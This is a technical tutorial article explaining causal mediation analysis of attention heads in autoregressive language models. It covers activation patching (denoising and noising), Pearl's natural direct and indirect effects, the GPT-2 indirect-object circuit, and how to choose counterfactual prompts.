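# Causal mediation analysis of attention heads in autoregressive language models

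## Attention heads, token probabilities and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Epidemiologists and social scientists use it, and researchers also apply it to attention heads in language models. Attention heads are small units that carry information from one word of a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Here the cause is a change in the prompt, the outcome is the probability the model gives to some next word, and the mediator is the vector that one head computes. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the head's vector with the one it computes on another prompt, and measures how much the probability changes.

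The procedure needs little code, but interpreting the result takes more care because there are two ways to do the overwriting. They can give quite different numbers for the same head, and published papers use the same name for both.

### From a prefix to next-token probabilities

An autoregressive language model gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

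P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

To generate text, the model computes a probability distribution over the next token, a sampling rule picks one token from it, and the model runs again with that token appended to its input. Most mediation experiments study a single step of this process, with a fixed prefix.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the computation inside one such turn. The model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum kept at that token's position. Every layer contains an attention block, made up of several heads, followed by a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Both compute their output from the current sum and add it back. The stream does no processing itself,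 and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because later layers receive earlier layers' results only through it. The sum is simplest in a model with one layer and no feed-forward network, where the final stream is the token embedding plus a vector for the token's position plus one vector from each head (*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, 2025).

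After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z is the logit of a token, its log-probability is therefore

log P(token) = z(token) − log Σ exp(z)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them. The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

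Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from each head, each feed-forward layer and the original embedding. This split is exact only if the scale factor in layer normalisation is held fixed. Modern models apply this rescaling step before each block and again before the unembedding. The scale factor depends on the whole stream, so changing one head's contribution slightly changes the weight of all the others.

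### What one head computes

Elhage and colleagues break an attention head's computation into steps. Here xⱼ denotes the residual stream at position j as the head receives it.

1. The head multiplies the stream at each position by its value matrix: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. For the position i at which it will write, it takes a weighted average of these value vectors: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The attention weights Aᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to one.
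3. It multiplies the average by its output matrix, hᵢ = W_O rᵢ, and adds hᵢ to the stream at position i.

The attention weights come from two further matrices. The query matrix turns the stream at position i into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position j into a key vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each j, and a softmax over the scores gives the weights. The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from them. A head often has only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so two heads can easily write to parts of the stream that do not overlap.

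The average in step 2 runs only over positions j ≤ i. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents each position from receiving information from later tokens. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire prompt, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains that the logits at that position determine the next token. Because of the mask, overwriting a head's vector at position i can change what later layers compute at i and at later positions, but not at earlier ones. If two prompts are identical up to some token, every head computes the same vectors on both up to that token, so swapping those vectors between the prompts has no effect.

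"Head output" means the vector that one head computes at one position. Papers differ on whether they take this vector before or after the output matrix is applied. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) takes it after, as hᵢ, while *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) takes it before, as rᵢ. The choice makes no difference when replacing the whole vector, because the output matrix is fixed and substituting either another prompt's rᵢ or the corresponding hᵢ adds the same vector to the residual stream.

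Software usually stacks the rᵢ of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, rather than computing each hᵢ separately. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each rᵢ by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the results. Replacing rᵢ also has a practical advantage in models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of keys and values. Replacing the shared values would alter several heads at once, whereas each head still has its own rᵢ.

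### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, predicts the last word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated similar sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, using only single-token names so that the model could predict the whole name in one step. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's average probability was 49%. The average logit difference, the indirect object's logit minus the repeated name's, was 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the repeated name.

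The sentence about Mary and John is the clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour to be explained. A mediation experiment also needs a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the clean one in the feature under study and as little as possible otherwise. Wang and colleagues kept the grammar of each sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one person as the recipient. For both prompts, the outcome is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" at the final word, "to". This difference should be near zero on the counterfactual prompt, which mentions neither name.

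Another possible counterfactual changes only the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Because of the causal mask, every head output before the changed word would then be identical in the two prompts, so an experiment could find no effect there. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several such variants of the sentence and the property each one isolates.

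Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work in GPT-2 small, and their account gives a concrete idea of what heads do. A simple procedure solves the task: collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and attend to the first, and their output signals that the name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the final word, attend to the second "John", and change the queries of certain heads in later layers so that these attend less to "John". The later heads are the Name Mover Heads. They attend from the final word to the names, with an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and copy what they find there into the stream, which raises that name's logit. Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so the Name Movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. (Other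 papers write L9H9 for 9.9.)

A head can strongly affect the output while contributing little to the logits directly. The S-Inhibition Heads, for example, act largely through the Name Movers. If a researcher overwrites the output of an S-Inhibition Head and runs the rest of the model, the Name Movers recompute their attention from the altered residual stream, and the change in the outcome includes this indirect effect.

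The term "direct effect" has two meanings here. Wang and colleagues call a head's effect "direct" when its output reaches the logits without passing through other heads. In mediation analysis with the head as mediator, the direct effect is the part of the *prompt's* effect that bypasses the head. Any effect that passes through the head is indirect, whatever route it takes afterwards.

### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

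The distinction between direct and indirect effects comes from medicine and the social sciences, where the two proved hard to separate. An exposure's indirect effect is the part relayed by an intermediate variable, and its direct effect is the rest. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) asked when a study can separate them. They found that adjusting for the intermediate variable, the usual method at the time, can give biased estimates. Even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people go through both conditions in turn, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

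*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines these two kinds of effect in terms that research on language models has since adopted. It illustrates them with a drug that acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, the mediator, which may itself affect the disease or make the drug work better or worse.

The total effect of the drug is the difference between recovery with it and recovery without it, when patients take whatever aspirin they like in both cases. Measuring the direct effect requires keeping the drug from changing aspirin intake. One way is for a doctor to prescribe the same dose of aspirin to everyone, which gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. Another is for each patient to take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. Pearl calls this version natural because aspirin, the mediator,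 stays at the level it would have had anyway.

Indirect effects are harder to isolate than direct effects. Fixing the aspirin dose blocks the path through aspirin, but holding a variable fixed can't block the drug's own action and leave the aspirin path open. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Any change in recovery is then due to the aspirin that the drug would have caused the patient to take, and not to the drug itself. This change is the natural indirect effect. Clinics generally can't measure it, because they would have to treat a patient to learn how much aspirin that patient would take with the drug, and the patient would then no longer be untreated.

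Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If this patient gets the drug but aspirin is kept at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If the patient gets the aspirin without the drug, again nothing happens, assuming that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, so the natural indirect effect is also zero. Yet the drug cures the patient when taken in the ordinary way. If the aspirin is instead taken away from the treated patient, the cure disappears, and the path through aspirin appears to account for all of it. Both results are correct, because one measures the effect of adding aspirin without the drug and the other measures the effect of removing aspirin while the patient is on the drug. Both measurements also apply to attention heads.

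### Four runs of the model

In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the drug and a head output takes the place of the aspirin. Let a be the clean prompt and a' the counterfactual one. M(a) is the head output on the clean prompt, M(a') is the output of the same head at the same position on the counterfactual prompt, and Y is the outcome, here the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Y(a', M(a)) is the outcome when the model runs on the counterfactual prompt but the head output is replaced with its clean value. Researchers call this patching. Every other component still applies its usual computation to whatever it receives, so everything downstream of the head responds to the patch.

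Four runs are enough to define all the effects. The outcomes in the last column are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Head output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | clean | as computed | 3.4 |
| Y(a') | counterfactual | as computed | 0.2 |
| Y(a', M(a)) | counterfactual | from the clean run | 0.9 |
| Y(a, M(a')) | clean | from the counterfactual run | 1.9 |

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the whole prompt changes from counterfactual to clean:

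TE = Y(a) − Y(a') = 3.4 − 0.2 = 3.2

Denoising means putting the clean head output into the run on the counterfactual prompt. The change it produces is the pure indirect effect:

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a') = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7

Noising means putting the counterfactual head output into the run on the clean prompt. The loss it produces is the total indirect effect:

TIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = 3.4 − 1.9 = 1.5

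"Mary" is about 30 times as likely as "John" on the clean prompt and 1.2 times as likely on the counterfactual one. Denoising this head raises the ratio from 1.2 to about 2.5, and noising it lowers the ratio from 30 to about 6.7. A real experiment would average each of these quantities over many pairs of prompts.

Heimersheim and Nanda write that denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They stress that the two tests are not symmetric. For the invented head, denoising would give 22% of the total effect and noising would give 47%. The difference between TIE and PIE, 0.8 here, is the interaction, which measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model receives the clean or the counterfactual prompt.

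*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2026) sets out both ways of splitting a total effect into direct and indirect effects. The pure direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while the head output is held at its counterfactual value, Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a') = 1.7. Adding the TIE gives the total effect, 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2. The total direct effect is the effect of changing the prompt while the head output is held at its clean value, Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) = 2.5. Adding the PIE gives the same total, 2.5 + 0.7 = 3.2.

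The two pure effects do not generally sum to the total effect. For the invented head they sum to 2.4, which is less than the total effect by exactly the interaction, and for Pearl's patient they sum to zero.

*CausalPrune* (2026), which presents a method for discarding tokens in vision-language models, makes this mistake. It equates the total effect with the sum of the two pure effects and justifies this by "cross-world independence". That assumption about how counterfactual quantities relate statistically allows researchers to estimate natural effects from ordinary data, but it does not make the pure effects sum to the total effect. They do so only when the interaction is zero, as it is in the linear models for which Pearl derives the simple sum.

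### One name for two quantities

Pearl defines the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its reference level, so it is the PIE when the counterfactual prompt is the reference. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to use the method on language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They follow Pearl's definition but take the unedited prompt as the reference, express the effect as a proportional change, and for heads replace the attention weights instead of the output vector. *CausalPrune* uses "natural indirect effect" in Pearl's sense too. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) also denoises, using the average of a head's output over clean runs and measuring the probability of the right answer, but calls the result the "causal indirect effect". The word "pure" belongs to the same tradition, and Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) treat "pure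 direct effect" and "natural direct effect" as synonyms in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*.

Other authors use the name for noising. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use "natural indirect effect" for what is here the TIE and keep "pure indirect effect" for Pearl's quantity. They explain in a footnote that they follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and chose this convention because noising is more common. A survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, uses just "indirect effect" and defines it as the outcome of a normal run minus that of the same run with the mediator replaced. If the normal run is on the clean prompt, this is again the TIE. One figure caption in the survey has the subtraction in the opposite order, so the sign is worth checking before comparing numbers. Nabi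 and Benkeser avoid the ambiguity by writing "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect" in full.

Part of the confusion comes from the choice of reference prompt. If researchers apply Pearl's formula to the change from the clean prompt to the counterfactual one, it gives Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a). For the invented head, this is −1.5, which is the TIE with its sign reversed. So even a paper that cites Pearl and copies the definition correctly may be reporting the result of noising. It is safer to check which prompt the model was processing when the researchers made the replacement than to rely on the effect's name.

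From here on, PIE always means the gain from denoising a head, and TIE the loss from noising it. Both are positive when the clean head output pushes the model towards its behaviour on the clean prompt. "Natural indirect effect" appears only as other authors' term, with the quantity they mean by it.

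## Why replacing a head's output is a mediation test

Patching makes it possible to intervene on a language model in a way that no clinic could in the drug and aspirin example. Whether the change it measures counts as a mediation effect depends on the model's causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity in the computation to every quantity that depends on it directly.

### The graph of one forward pass

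A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each. Root variables take their values from outside the model. Every other variable is a function of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving the other equations unchanged.

A neural network comes with a causal graph, whereas medical researchers usually have to argue for one from background knowledge. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes simple feed-forward networks as causal models in which the inputs are the roots, the neurons' activations are the other variables, and the weights, biases and activation function supply the equations. Vig and colleagues treat a whole language model as a causal graph without loops, in which every component is a descendant of the input and an ancestor of the output. *Why Do Large Language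 Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) labels the same graph in mediation terms, with the prompt as treatment, the output distribution as outcome and the components between them as candidate mediators.

In a transformer's causal graph, the prompt tokens are the roots, and each has an arrow to the residual stream at its own position. Each layer changes the stream's value, so the stream after each layer is a separate variable. Within a layer, a head's output at position i has incoming arrows from the streams at positions 1 to i and one outgoing arrow, to the stream at position i. Feed-forward layers add arrows only within a position. The final stream at the last position leads to the next-token distribution and so to the logit difference.

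The arrows in a causal graph alone give little information about any particular head. *The Tangled Web They Weave* points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so the resulting graph merely reproduces the architecture. Patching is informative because it measures the size of an effect for a particular pair of prompts.

The researcher also chooses to use heads as the nodes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) note in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* that the nodes of such a graph can be merged or split without changing the function it computes. A layer, a head and a single neuron are all legitimate mediators, and the graph gives no reason to prefer one.

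### From one token to a whole text

To generate text, the model has to pick a token and read it back in. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write this as a structural causal model. In slightly simplified notation, step i consists of three equations:

Dᵢ = f(Sᵢ₋₁)

Tᵢ = g(Dᵢ, Uᵢ)

Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ followed by Tᵢ

Here S₀ is the prompt and Sᵢ is the text after i generated tokens. The network f turns the text so far into a distribution Dᵢ over the next token, and the sampler g picks the token Tᵢ using Dᵢ and random noise Uᵢ. The prompt and the noise variables are the roots, and are all independent of one another.

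*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses the same structure, with a single random number between 0 and 1 as the noise at each step. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.6, "the" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. A simple sampler lays these probabilities end to end, so that a number below 0.6 yields "Mary" and a number from 0.6 to 0.9 yields "the". The distribution and the random number together determine the token, so with these probabilities 0.72 always yields "the".

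The whole graph then has these parts:

| Variable | Depends directly on |
|---|---|
| Prompt token | nothing in the model (the researcher sets it) |
| Head output at position i | residual streams at positions 1 to i, as they enter the layer |
| Next-token distribution after position i | final residual stream at position i |
| Sampling noise for one step | nothing (an independent random draw) |
| Sampled token | the distribution and the noise for that step |
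| Residual stream at a generated token's position, before the first layer | that token (and its position) |

A sampled token influences head outputs at its own position and every later one and, through those outputs, every later next-token distribution. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) describes this as a coupling over time between a model's outputs and its internal states. The prompt is fixed from outside, but the model produces a growing share of the context as it generates.

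The causal mask prevents this feedback from creating a loop. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, implements the mask by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

A single forward pass would have no loops even without the causal mask, since every arrow in the graph leads to a later point in the stack of layers. The mask matters when the model processes tokens it has generated. Without it, a token sampled at position 12 would change the head outputs at position 5 that had helped to select it, so the graph would need a separate copy of every head output for each generation step. The mask keeps the head output at position 5 unchanged as the text grows.

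One can therefore list all the variables so that every arrow points forward: everything at position 1, layer by layer, then everything at position 2, and so on, with each sampled token placed just before the position it occupies. So a patch can't alter earlier head outputs or tokens the model has already written. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) show in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* that this kind of ordering still works for texts of unlimited length, because the chain of causes behind any variable ends after finitely many steps. They also include the model's weights among the variables, so editing the weights is an intervention in the same graph.

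### Where chance enters

The sampling noise at each step directly affects only the token sampled at that step. The next-token distribution is computed before that token is sampled, so the noise cannot affect it. With a fixed prompt and fixed weights, and with training-time randomness such as dropout switched off, a single forward pass determines the log-probability of "Mary", whether or not the run is patched. For one pair of prompts, the four runs therefore give the total effect, PIE and TIE without sampling error. The uncertainty in a published average comes from the choice of prompts.

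Sampling would be a poor substitute for reading the probabilities directly. If the probability of "Mary" is 0.49, an estimate from 1,000 sampled tokens has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If a token's probability is one in a million, 1,000 samples will almost certainly not contain it, yet its log-probability may change substantially under a patch. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) also notes that someone who can only read a model's text has to run it many times to estimate the distribution, while someone with access to the model's internals gets it from one run.

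Sampling the first token introduces randomness. The distribution for the second token depends on the first, so the log-probability of the second generated token has no single value until the researcher fixes the first token or averages over the possible ones.

Researchers disagree about how to represent the sampling step. Beckers distinguishes a literal reading, in which a pseudo-random number generator makes the whole process deterministic, from an idealised one, in which each token is a random variable with the distribution the network computed. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues instead use a specific sampling method, the Gumbel-max model. The choice matters for questions about individual texts, such as how this story would have continued if the hero had had another name. Two samplers can produce every token with the same probability and still give different answers to such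 questions. If the simple sampler above laid out its probabilities in reverse order, the random number 0.72 would yield "Mary" instead of "the".

This dispute does not affect the mediation of a next-token log-probability. The network gives all of these samplers the same distribution, and the outcome is a function of that distribution.

Experiments on generated text can violate the independence of the noise. Simmons assumes that whoever sets the prompt can't see the random numbers and adapt the prompt to them. A researcher who samples one reply to each prompt and keeps only the prompts that received a refusal violates this assumption, because the noise then affects which prompts are in the study. The same happens in a conversation when the user's second message responds to a sampled reply. Treating the whole conversation so far as a fixed prompt solves the problem for effects on the next token,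 but the results then apply only to conversations selected in that way.

### The world that nobody observes

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment over the same period. Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in a 1986 paper. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, explains that researchers therefore can't estimate effects on individuals and instead estimate population averages. A randomised trial is enough to estimate the average total effect, because each group shows what would have happened on average to the other.

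*Bayesian Mediation Analysis for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) calls the missing-data problem in mediation a stronger challenge than the usual one. As with the aspirin, learning a person's M(a') requires giving them a', which rules out giving them a. Robins and colleagues call Y(a, M(a')) a cross-world quantity because it combines parts of two situations that can't both occur. A randomised trial has a group for a and a group for a', but no group for the combination.

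Vig and colleagues observe that language models don't have this problem, because researchers can produce the output for the same sentence under any intervention. In their example, the prompt "The nurse said that" gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. Researchers can compute the total effect for this one sentence from these two ratios, without a second group of sentences.

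This is possible because the model computes a fixed function of its input and keeps nothing from one run to the next. Chatzi and colleagues therefore call language models stateless. The second run starts from the same weights as the first, with no trace of the earlier prompt, whereas a patient who switches treatments halfway through a trial may still feel the effects of the first treatment. According to Beckers, everyone agrees that when a model's output is deterministic, running it on a different prompt shows what it would have produced if that had been the prompt.

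Patching produces the cross-world outcome Y(a, M(a')) directly, because it runs the model on input a with the head's output from input a'. Inserting a stored value relies on an assumption that *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* calls cross-world consistency, which says that if M(a') has the value m, then Y(a, M(a')) equals Y(a, m). This can fail in medicine, because an aspirin taken on a doctor's orders may not have the same effect as one taken by choice. A head's output is a list of numbers, and later layers receive the same numbers whether the head computed them or the researcher inserted them.

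Nabi and Benkeser call the equality Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a) the composition property. It can be used to check the code, because patching a head with its own output from the same prompt should leave the outcome unchanged, apart from rounding error. If the outcome changes by more than that, the patch is probably going into the wrong layer, head or position.

### What studies of people have to assume

Since researchers can't observe the cross-world quantity in people, they have to infer it from data on the two ordinary conditions. Statisticians say that an effect is identified when such data, together with stated assumptions, determine its value. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?* gives a typical list of assumptions. The study concerns people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The treatment is CPR from a bystander, and the mediator is whether the patient's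 circulation returned before they reached hospital. The study needs the following to hold, after adjustment for what it measured:

- Nothing unmeasured influences both the treatment and the outcome.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both the treatment and the mediator.
- Nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome.
- No common cause of the mediator and the outcome is itself affected by the treatment.

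Randomising the treatment deals with only the first two. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (Linden, 2026) examines how far employment explains the effect of a randomly assigned welfare-to-work programme on mothers' depressive symptoms. Which mothers then found a job was not randomised. If better health before the experiment made a mother both more likely to find work and less likely to become depressed, employment would seem to reduce depressive symptoms more than it did.

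It is even harder to meet the condition that the treatment must not affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In the CPR study, the heart's initial rhythm violates this condition because ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, when CPR may already have changed it. The study therefore treats its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

Researchers must also assume cross-world independence, which means that, among people with the same measured characteristics, the mediator value a person would have under one treatment carries no information about how they would respond to a given mediator value under the other treatment. The CPR study and the review of observational research both use "cross-world independence" as another name for the condition on treatment-affected common causes. Jiang, Hughes and Hejazi (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Indirect Effects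 When Mediators Are Left-Censored*, list the two separately and add that no experimental design, even a randomised one, can enforce cross-world independence.

Robins and colleagues show with an example how it can fail unnoticed. Some villagers join a trial that randomly assigns a drug for river blindness, and the others decide for themselves whether to buy it. Being in the trial is the treatment, taking the drug is the mediator, and eyesight is the outcome. The drug sometimes harms the eyes, and only trial participants have a clinic that can treat this side effect. People differ in how willing they are to accept medical care.

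Outside the trial, this willingness affects who takes the drug, but it has no other effect on eyesight because there is no clinic to visit. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who takes the drug. Drug-taking and eyesight therefore have no common cause within either group, and the ordinary checks succeed. But the people who would have bought the drug outside the trial are also the ones who would use the clinic inside it, so whether a person would take the drug outside the trial predicts what their eyesight would be inside it.

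The assumption matters because it justifies the standard formula for the average cross-world outcome, which Pearl called the mediation formula:

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σₘ E[Y | a, m] · P(m | a')

The formula takes the average outcome under treatment a at each mediator value m and weights it by how often m occurs under a'. This is right only if people whose mediator would be m under a' respond to a and m the same way as everyone else.

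Without that assumption, the data may barely constrain the cross-world recovery rate. Suppose that half of untreated patients would take aspirin, and that half of treated patients recover, both among those who take aspirin and among those who don't. The mediation formula gives a cross-world recovery rate of 50%. Robins and colleagues also derive bounds that don't require cross-world independence, which here run from 0% to 100%. The rate would be 100% if each treated patient recovered if and only if their aspirin use matched what it would have been without treatment. Observing patients with and without treatment can't rule this out.

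Statisticians have responded by estimating different quantities. Nabi and Benkeser describe one family, interventional effects, in which each person is assigned a mediator value drawn at random from the distribution under the other treatment. This avoids the cross-world pairing, but interventional effects measure the result of shifting a whole distribution and need not describe a mechanism in any individual.

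### Why a patching experiment can do without them

The researcher chooses both prompts and runs the model on each, so no hidden factor determines which sentences get the clean version. This removes confounding between the prompt and either the head's output or the outcome. If the prompts also differ in something other than the feature under study, such as length, the measured effect includes the effect of that difference. The treatment is then poorly chosen, but the measurement is still correct for the full change between the prompts.

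In a transformer, the prompt tokens and all earlier heads can be common causes of a head's output and the outcome. If a researcher recorded one head over thousands of prompts and found that its output correlated with the probability of "Mary", an earlier head that influences both might explain the correlation. Patching avoids this problem because the inserted value doesn't depend on anything in the current run. Mueller and colleagues use Pearl's do-operator to distinguish setting a variable from observing it. In PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a'), both runs use the same prompt, and every component that isn't downstream of the head has the same value in both, so only the patch can cause the difference.

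Almost every patching experiment violates the assumption that the treatment doesn't affect any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Changing the prompt changes the earlier heads, which feed both the head under study and the routes around it. This structure is called a recanting witness. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that every head has such a route around it, made up of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. In studies of people, this structure blocks identification because the researcher would need to know the common cause in two states at once. In a model, both states are available. During the run for Y(a', M(a)), an earlier head has its counterfactual value on all routes around the patched head, while its clean value has already influenced the stored vector.

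Cross-world independence also becomes unnecessary. That assumption makes up for not knowing which mediator value belongs to which person. A patching experiment puts the head's output vector from the clean version of a sentence into the counterfactual version of the same sentence, so the pairing is known. Assuming independence would also be risky, because a sentence template that makes one head respond strongly on the clean prompt may well make later heads more sensitive to that head's output on the counterfactual prompt, and the mediation formula would miss this.

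The formula has a more basic problem inside a network. It requires positivity, which means that every relevant mediator value must sometimes occur under both treatments. In a deterministic model, a head has only one output for each prompt, so an unpatched run on prompt a never produces M(a') unless M(a) and M(a') happen to be equal.

For vision-language models, *CausalPrune* assumes cross-world independence, derives the mediation formula, and concludes that ordinary forward passes are enough to calculate an image token's effects without any intervention. However, if the rest of the image and the text stay fixed, the mediator has a single value for each value of the token, so ordinary runs never combine one token value with the mediator value produced by another. If the rest of the image varies, it can influence both the mediator and the outcome, which makes the independence assumption doubtful.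 A patched run avoids both problems but takes some extra computation. That matters for a method meant to speed models up, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to hold.

The experiment also measures an effect for each prompt pair, which studies of people can't do. These values show whether a head with an average PIE of 0.7 contributes about 0.7 on every pair, or 7 on a tenth of them and nothing on the rest.

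### What the graph does not guarantee

The number measures the effect of overwriting the head's output vector with a specific value in a specific run, while everything downstream responds as usual. Papers often go on to say that a head "carries" some piece of information to the output, but that claim needs more evidence than a correctly computed effect.

A head's output can reach the logits by many routes, and patching it affects all of them at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a two-layer network in which the first layer's output goes both directly to the final sum and into the second layer. Replacing that output measures the combined effect of both routes. To separate the routes, they give each receiving component its own copy of the first layer's output and change only the copy on the route of interest.

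They applied this method to a two-layer attention-only transformer with two induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The simplest account is that these heads take one input from a single earlier head and the rest directly from the tokens. Keeping only those routes explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss, on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring these heads and 100% means matching the full model on every example. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. Patching a whole induction head would have measured its effect correctly, but it would not have shown that the simplest account of the heads' inputs fails to explain most of their effect.

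A small effect is also weak evidence that a head does nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes two ways counterfactual tests can mislead. In overdetermination, several components each suffice for the same result, so replacing any one of them changes little and the test misses them all. Counterfactual dependence is also not transitive. An early head may affect a later head that affects the output, even though the output doesn't depend on the early head. This can happen if the early head changes only a part of the later head's output that has no influence on the token in question. In both cases the measured effect is correct, but it shouldn't be read as a complete list of causes.

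Finally, the graph does not guarantee that a patched run resembles anything the model does in ordinary use. The equations return an output for any vector the researcher inserts, including an average over many prompts that no single prompt would produce. Even a vector from a real prompt is combined with a residual stream from a different one, and there may be no ordinary input that produces both. *The Tangled Web They Weave* avoids such combinations by changing the input and running the unmodified network on it. Every activation is then one the network can reach, but the researcher can no longer change one head while holding the rest of the prompt's influence fixed.

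## Choosing the prompt pair and the replacement value

A head can mediate only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. If the head's output is the same on both, its PIE and TIE are zero, even if the model relies heavily on it. The choice of counterfactual prompt therefore determines what the experiment measures.

### Three counterfactuals for one sentence

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its right answer, "Mary", is the first name in the sentence, and one name occurs twice. Each of these counterfactuals changes a different combination of those properties:

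| Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | Place of the answer | Does a name repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | second name | yes |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | first name | yes |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to | none | none | no |

The first counterfactual changes only the name before "gave", while the second exchanges the two names throughout. Suppose a head's output at the final word steers later heads away from the second name in the sentence, whatever that name is. This head should show an effect with the first counterfactual, because the name to avoid is now the first one. It should show little or no effect with the full exchange, because the repeated name is still in second place and the head's output should be much the same on both prompts. A head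 that copies the name itself would show an effect with either counterfactual.

Neither contrast can reveal a head that only detects that some name occurs twice, because a name occurs twice in both prompts. A prompt with three unrelated names does expose such a head, but it also changes everything else about the names, so a large effect doesn't show which property the head carries. No row of the table exposes a head that raises the logits of all names equally, because every sentence calls for a name, though the model may need that head to produce a name at all.

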